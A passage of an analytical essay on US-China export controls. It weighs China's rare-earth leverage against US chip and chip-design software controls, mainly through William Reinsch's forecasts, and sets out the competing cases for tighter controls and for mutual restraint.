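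Reinsch's estimate of China's strength rose within a month. He at first attributed the slow licences to routine checks on products and destinations, which his old bureau also makes. By June he thought that cautious mid-level officials were only part of the explanation, and that Beijing was also deliberately showing Washington its leverage. After the London talks he wrote that "China has leverage and used it adroitly", but warned that he was partly speculating because neither government had published the text. In his view, China's use of its leverage upset Trump's plan to force concessions by threatening to restrict access to the American market.

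Reinsch predicted in May that Washington would refuse to weaken its technology controls, and he was only partly right. Washington kept its older chip controls in London, but at Busan it suspended the affiliates rule in a direct trade with China. His expectation that China would give up little has been more accurate.

By May 2026 Reinsch was describing the United States and China as equals. In his CSIS column *A Summit of Equals*, he noted that American officials did not appear to have raised their usual complaints about overcapacity, subsidies, intellectual property theft and barriers to the Chinese market. He read this as an implicit admission that the United States had "limited leverage to force the changes it would like to see". He translated the summit's slogan, "constructive strategic stability", as "don't rock the boat", and argued that it meant accepting a relationship of equals while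 both governments tried to gain time. He thought this was realistic, but doubted Trump would ever admit it.

The column doesn't mention rare earths, so it would be wrong to cite it as Reinsch's verdict on the mineral controls. The changes he wanted, such as an end to overcapacity, would alter how China's whole economy works. Washington might be unable to force those changes even if China refined no rare earths, and Reinsch traces American resignation on this point to the Biden years. Trump may also have dropped the old complaints because he cared more about soybeans and aircraft. *Leverage* and what happened at Busan are better evidence that the mineral controls in particular restrain Washington.

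### Who has more leverage

Derek Scissors, of the American Enterprise Institute, went much further than Reinsch at an event in July 2025. He asked whether Chinese leverage had ended Washington's ability to do anything meaningful on export controls, and answered "yes", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese May Have Gained Export Control Leverage Over US, Expert Says*. David Feith, a former State Department official, disagreed. He said Washington held more leverage because it could still restrict many things China needs, including in semiconductors, but he worried that Americans would talk themselves out of using it.

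Events since then have fit Scissors's view better, though "ended" was too strong. Washington did issue the affiliates rule that September, then suspended it after China responded. Baskaran and Schwartz conclude that rare-earth controls have repeatedly restrained American use of tariffs, sanctions and export controls. Feith is probably right about the stock of unused measures. But a threat gives leverage only if the other side expects it to be carried out, and Beijing has now seen Washington withdraw two new measures in exchange for minerals.

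The same deals show American pressure working. China agreed to resume magnet exports while the software curbs were in force, and shelved its October package while the United States was threatening a 100 percent tariff for November 1. Patricia Kim, another of the Brookings scholars, describes two countries that each control something the other needs. Her description fits the record better than the view that either country has a clear advantage. China's advantage is mainly speed, since car factories ran short of parts within weeks, while a chip control may take years to have its full effect.

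Others thought China had asked for too much. Ma (2025), in *China's rare earth limits may have 'gone too far this time'*, reported just before Busan that Washington was gathering support amid a global backlash. Dezenski and Swift (2025), in *China is overplaying its hand on rare earth materials*, argued that the market is small, innovation is closing the gap, and allied countries are building other supply faster than many people realize. But the small market helps both sides. China loses little revenue by withholding rare earths, and other governments can afford to subsidize a replacement industry, though money can't easily shorten the time it takes to build one.

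### Whether the leverage is wearing away

In July 2023, before the gallium controls took effect, Seaman argued that once a country shows it will use a chokepoint, its position starts to erode because buyers look for other suppliers. Reinsch makes a similar argument about American controls in a 2026 CSIS column, *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He says strict controls push buyers towards alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them, with night-vision equipment and encryption among his examples. He doesn't apply the argument to Chinese minerals there, but his reasoning doesn't depend on which country imposes the controls.

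Governments have responded. By CSIS's count, the Trump administration has committed over $7.3 billion to rare-earth projects. The Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials in July 2025 and promised to buy all the magnets from the company's second American plant for ten years. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 per kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, the light rare earths in most strong magnets. Washington has also signed agreements with Australia, Japan, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia.

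Output has grown much more slowly than the spending. The United States produced 8,900 tonnes of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, its most in decades but only a third of what it consumed. China supplied 71 percent of the imports, or nearly half of all the rare earths Americans used. Baskaran and Schwartz call the year's gain in output "modest". They expect the projects with purchase agreements to meet much of America's defence needs by the end of the decade, but are unsure whether they will meet commercial demand, especially for heavy rare earths.

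Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths the longest. After China restricted its supply in 2010, Japan began investing abroad, and a government agency put $250 million into Lynas. Lynas did not produce dysprosium until 2025, and when China restricted sales to Japan again in 2026, Japanese magnet imports still fell sharply. Seaman was right that China's leverage would erode, but in Japan's case the erosion is still incomplete after a decade and a half.

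China can also slow the development of new mines and separation plants by selling more. Scarcity makes these projects look profitable, and outside experts told S&P Global that looser licensing could lower prices enough to make some of them unprofitable. Nick Trickett, an analyst at S&P Global, also expected looser licensing to hurt American projects, but thought they would survive if Washington kept its price floors and compensated them for higher costs. MP's price floor, however, doesn't cover dysprosium or terbium, whose prices outside China could fall the most.

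Pentagon rules will bar defence manufacturers from using Chinese rare-earth materials and magnets from January 1, 2027, an early test of Beijing's leverage. Baskaran and Schwartz doubted in 2026 that manufacturers could comply without much more capacity outside China. The suspension of China's October package is due to lapse nine days after the ban begins.

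## What the controls imply for escalation in technology competition

Washington and Beijing are both paying to develop substitutes, Washington for Chinese rare earths and Beijing for American chip technology. These efforts affect escalation, in which each side responds to a measure with a broader or more harmful one. A country targeted by an export control retaliates with its own and funds a substitute. As the substitute improves, the original control does less harm, and the government that imposed it must either accept that or extend the control to more goods, companies or countries. Each extension gives the other side a new measure to respond to.

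Controls also grow because companies design around their limits. In CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, Reinsch gave the example of the 1983 US tariffs on Japanese motorcycles with engines over 700 cubic centimetres. Within months, manufacturers were selling motorcycles with 695cc engines. Similarly, after the United States limited chip exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia built slower chips for China that stayed within the limits. A year later Washington restricted those chips too, and extended its rules to 43 more countries to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through them. China's controls expanded from two metals in 2023 to 12 rare earths and some foreign-made goods in the October 2025 package.

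The fastest escalation came in spring 2025. In CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, four of Reinsch's colleagues write that China stopped rare-earth exports "entirely" in mid-May, after the US Commerce Department clarified its rules on a Huawei AI chip. "Entirely" is too strong for magnets, which China kept exporting in much smaller amounts. Washington then restricted chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics, and suspended licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. Ethane has no clear security use, which supports the researchers' view that both governments were by then choosing which goods to restrict based on the harm the restrictions could do.

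### Why Reinsch expects controls to wear out

Reinsch discussed the American side of this process in a ChinaTalk interview, *Trump's Semis Trade Policy*, on April 18, 2025, two weeks after China imposed its first rare-earth controls. He said China had been moving towards its own technology for a decade, so the US chip controls hadn't changed its strategy but had "accelerated their timeline". The transcript dates the controls to "October 2nd", which must be a slip for October 7, 2022. Reinsch had already made the same points about the October 2022 controls in a CSIS column, *Designing Out U.S. Technology*.

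That column distinguishes two ways of escaping a control. Design-out means replacing US parts or technology with those of a supplier that US rules don't reach. Designing around means inventing something that makes the controlled technology unnecessary. Chinese firms have done this by packaging several less advanced chips together so that they perform like a more advanced one.

Reinsch worries that American companies could fall behind if they lose sales in China, because they pay for research out of sales. He thinks the long-run damage to US security could outweigh the security benefit of US export controls. Chipmaking equipment companies have the most to lose, since China provides about 40 percent of their sales. Reinsch made an earlier version of this argument in CSIS's *Trade Controls Are a Limited Tool of Foreign Policy* (2020). He wrote that for decades Washington let rivals buy older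 technology, which kept them a generation or two behind and dependent on American suppliers. In his view, that policy stopped working once China could develop alternatives.

Reinsch thinks controls can be useful even when they only slow a rival down. In the interview, he gave the example of Iran's nuclear programme. A government that tries to stop Iran from getting any centrifuges will fail, but it might hold Iran to 25,000 instead of 100,000, make each cost five times as much, and stretch the work from three years to ten. The delay helps only if the country imposing the control uses the time to advance.

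Reinsch added that this standard doesn't satisfy hawks in Congress, who want absolute results. That helps explain escalation, because people who expect total denial see every smuggled chip as a reason for another rule. China's mineral controls do fairly well by Reinsch's standard, because they have made dysprosium far more expensive for American companies, even though those companies can still get it.

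### The evidence from chip-design software

Chip-design software is a good test case for design-out. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market, and few other companies offer software for the whole design process. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch and Junusova (2025) put Chinese developers' share of their home market at 6.24 percent in 2018, 11.5 percent in 2020 and 12.5 percent in 2022. A complete cut-off of foreign software would therefore have affected about 94 percent of the Chinese market in 2018 and 88 percent in 2022.

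This erosion was slow, and most of it came before Washington restricted software for the most advanced chips in August 2022. The US sanctions on Huawei, which began in 2019, may have contributed. TrendForce's *China's EDA Self-Sufficiency Tops 10% in 2024* (2025) puts China's self-sufficiency that year at just over 10 percent. That suggests no obvious surge after the controls, though the two sources may not count in the same way. Reinsch and Junusova's figures for the three leaders' share of the Chinese market range from about 70 to over 80 percent.

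Market share may also overstate China's progress, because a chip designer needs software for every step and Chinese products cover only about 70 percent of the categories. Chinese developers spend $270 million a year on research, compared with about $4.6 billion worldwide. Reinsch and Junusova cite experts who expect China to need at least another decade to produce leading software. Meanwhile, Chinese companies keep using software they bought before the restrictions, or buy it through shell companies and resellers.

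The two authors conclude that shortages of skilled workers and weak enforcement threaten US economic security in this field more than design-out does. Chip-equipment companies and a design-software industry group, which would generally gain from looser controls, paid for the report. The conclusion is more credible because it doesn't give these funders the strongest possible argument for loosening them. An earlier volume of CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, on manufacturing equipment, has a much more alarmed tone and says US policy "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American tools.

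Washington's brief cut-off of chip-design software in 2025 may yet lead to design-out. According to CSIS, Beijing moved money to Chinese developers and continued the effort after Washington restored access. Design-out could begin this way, but it would take years to show up in sales. In May 2026 the three leaders still held over 85 percent of the world market, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026).

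### How Reinsch's forecast turned out

In the ChinaTalk interview, Reinsch also compared the two governments in the tariff war to sumo wrestlers, who stomp and glare before they make contact. He predicted that the governments would eventually meet and cut their tariffs, though he saw no scenario in which the rates fell below 10 percent. He expected Trump to then settle for Chinese promises to buy American goods, as he had in his first term, though China never kept those earlier promises.

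Negotiators met in Geneva the next month, and Trump and Xi met that October and three times in 2026, most recently in Shenzhen on November 19. The posturing continued after Geneva with the software curbs, the affiliates rule and China's October package. Reinsch's forecast covered tariffs and purchases but not rare earths, which turned out to matter at least as much.

Reinsch's 10 percent floor has held exactly on the Chinese side. China still charges an extra 10 percent on American goods and has suspended another 24 percentage points until January 10, 2027, according to Reuters' *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026). Washington's new tariffs stood at 30 percent after the Geneva talks. Bruegel's *The Trump–Xi summit* (2025) reports that Washington halved the fentanyl-related part to 10 percent in October 2025. That brought the total down to about 20 percent. Courts have since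 held the emergency tariffs invalid, and Washington plans to replace them under another law.

Reinsch didn't foresee that judges might remove the tariffs, but the total American rate has probably stayed above 10 percent. The South China Morning Post put it at 47 percent after the October 2025 deal, so about 27 points came from other duties. The two governments have discussed cutting tariffs on $60 billion of goods, which could take some products below his 10 percent floor. However, China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen talks changed no tariffs.

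Reinsch was about half right on purchases. China's promises to buy American goods did come back, but it is keeping the largest farm pledge so far. By the American account, China promised to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 (Policy Magazine). In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said China was keeping that promise but falling short on other farm goods (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026).

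### When security controls become bargaining chips

A government should keep a security control for as long as the danger lasts, but a control is useful as a bargaining chip only if the government is willing to give it up. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, Washington used to keep security controls separate from bargaining, and changed them only when the threat, the technology or an adversary's behaviour changed.

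Reinsch and Junusova argue that the London deal of June 2025, which exchanged chip-design software for faster rare-earth licences, ended this separation. They warn that Beijing may now ask for more, such as relief from European limits on lithography machines. Once controls can win concessions, both governments also have a reason to impose new controls just to trade them away.

Reinsch objected more strongly to Washington taking a share of Nvidia's H20 revenue. In CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* he wrote that this signalled "U.S. national security is up for sale", and he feared that officials would extend the practice. They later extended it to the H200, claiming a larger share, and Trump said Intel and others would get a similar offer, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

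Reinsch doesn't oppose chip exports in principle. In CSIS's *Export Controls: The Perennial Debate Continues*, he agreed with the White House that friendly countries should build on American technology, but thought Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were the wrong countries to trust with it. He expected chips sold there to end up in Russia or China.

The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, suggests that access to rare earths could make up for the added security risk of H20 chip sales. This is a reasonable argument, since weapons need rare-earth magnets and the exchange might leave the United States safer overall. But Beijing could slow its export licences again as soon as next month, and Washington would have no way to take back the chips already delivered.

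A panellist quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China* (2025) expected European and other governments to back away from reducing their dependence on China if Washington kept bargaining with its export controls. A Dutch minister who restricts a Dutch company at Washington's request takes a political risk, and looks foolish if Washington then trades away its own restrictions.

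Bargaining can also block controls that Washington wants for security reasons. CSIS found that after the October 2025 truce, the United States had effectively paused every export control action that might affect China. That pause appears to have ended. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported on November 20 that analysts saw new US curbs on AI chips as a test of the truce. Four days later, China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban anyway. This is slight evidence against Reinsch's claim that China always retaliates, though Beijing may simply be waiting.

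Reinsch's column *Loopholes Are for Exporters, Not Just Taxpayers* came out that same day, according to CSIS. The day before, he had appeared in a podcast episode about US controls on remote access, or renting chips through the cloud without importing them. The column may be about the same gap in the rules, but the title isn't enough to tell what he argued.

### The case for tighter chip controls

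Supporters of tighter controls can start from Reinsch's own premise that China wanted self-sufficiency all along. If so, selling it more chips won't change its mind, and holding back on controls only helps it in the meantime. Reinsch partly agrees. He wrote in August 2025 that neither denying China the technology nor flooding its market would change its plans.

The disagreement is over whether the controls delay China more than they speed it up. They withhold good equipment, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from one another. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, thinks the delay is much larger. He calls computing power China's main chokepoint in AI, and notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. These executives have a motive to complain because they'd like the controls lifted,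 but they'd be unlikely to do so if Chinese chips were just as good.

*Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, calls the US controls a "strategic speed bump" that was never meant to stop progress completely. Reinsch's centrifuge example makes nearly the same point, so he is closer to defenders of the controls on their purpose than his warnings about design-out suggest. They disagree about how far controls should go. In *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (2026), Fedasiuk and Torres argue that controls slowed China's chip industry but that older foreign equipment is now helping it narrow the gap. Their argument would favour restricting more equipment, which would cost American toolmakers more of the sales that Reinsch wants to protect.

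This camp also cites the mineral controls to argue that yielding to pressure invites more of it. Kyle Chan wrote in the Brookings commentary on the October 2025 summit that China had learned it "pays to push back" and had twice found rare-earth controls to be its strongest leverage. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that the détente on export controls was disastrous.

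But Washington may have eased some chip controls for other reasons. Lawfare attributes Trump's reversal to months of pressure from Nvidia's chief executive. If that is right, resisting China's pressure over minerals wouldn't have kept the chip controls in place.

### The case for mutual restraint

In CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, Reinsch's colleagues propose that Washington and Beijing both limit how they use export controls. They ask Washington to return to controls with a real security purpose and to enforce those with smaller groups of allies. They also want it to negotiate standards with Beijing for listing goods, listing and delisting companies, checking who uses the goods, and applying rules abroad.

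The argument is partly commercial. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of chip and information technology companies, 56 percent said US licence reviews took more than 180 days on average, and 54 percent had lost business because of delays. Customers who wait six months for approval have good reason to find a supplier elsewhere, so a licensing requirement can lead them to design out US technology even if officials approve every application.

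The proposal's weak point is that Beijing has benefited from the present arrangement. China's April 2025 controls remain in force and still make Washington cautious, and the CSIS researchers don't explain what would persuade Beijing to give up that advantage. Each government also regards the other's security reasons as a pretext, so they would struggle to agree on which controls were legitimate. Still, the researchers expect the arms race to continue without such talks, and Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026) warned that new US competitive measures could set off another round.

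Reinsch has made no known statement on this proposal. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he prefers that the United States "run faster" than its rivals, because he thinks both strict and loose controls fail. That advice fits either policy but doesn't help an official decide whether to approve a particular chip.

### Evidence that would favour each

Evidence from chipmaking equipment could show which effect of the controls is larger. If Chinese factories are catching up mainly by using older foreign machines, as Fedasiuk and Torres argue, tighter controls would probably slow them. If they are catching up by using Chinese machines that nobody would have bought before 2022, Reinsch is right about design-out and further restrictions would achieve less. The software figures so far support the case for tighter controls, since Chinese developers gained more home market share before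 the 2022 restrictions than after.

Beijing's behavior when it has no new American measure to answer would show whether concessions invite more pressure. The October 2025 package doesn't settle this because it followed both the London concessions and the affiliates rule. The year after the truce seems to support the case for restraint more. China imposed no broad new mineral control on the United States, and it listed American firms in June 2026 in response to a longer American list.

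China imposed export controls on Japan in January 2026, during the truce with Washington, and rare-earth shipments to Japan fell 78 percent in the first two months, according to CSIS. Washington's concessions may not have caused the controls, but they evidently didn't protect Japan, a US ally.

The new chip curbs Washington imposed in November make it harder to draw conclusions from what happens when the suspensions expire in January 2027. If Beijing lets its suspended rules return, supporters of restraint can blame the curbs, while supporters of tighter controls can blame a year of concessions.
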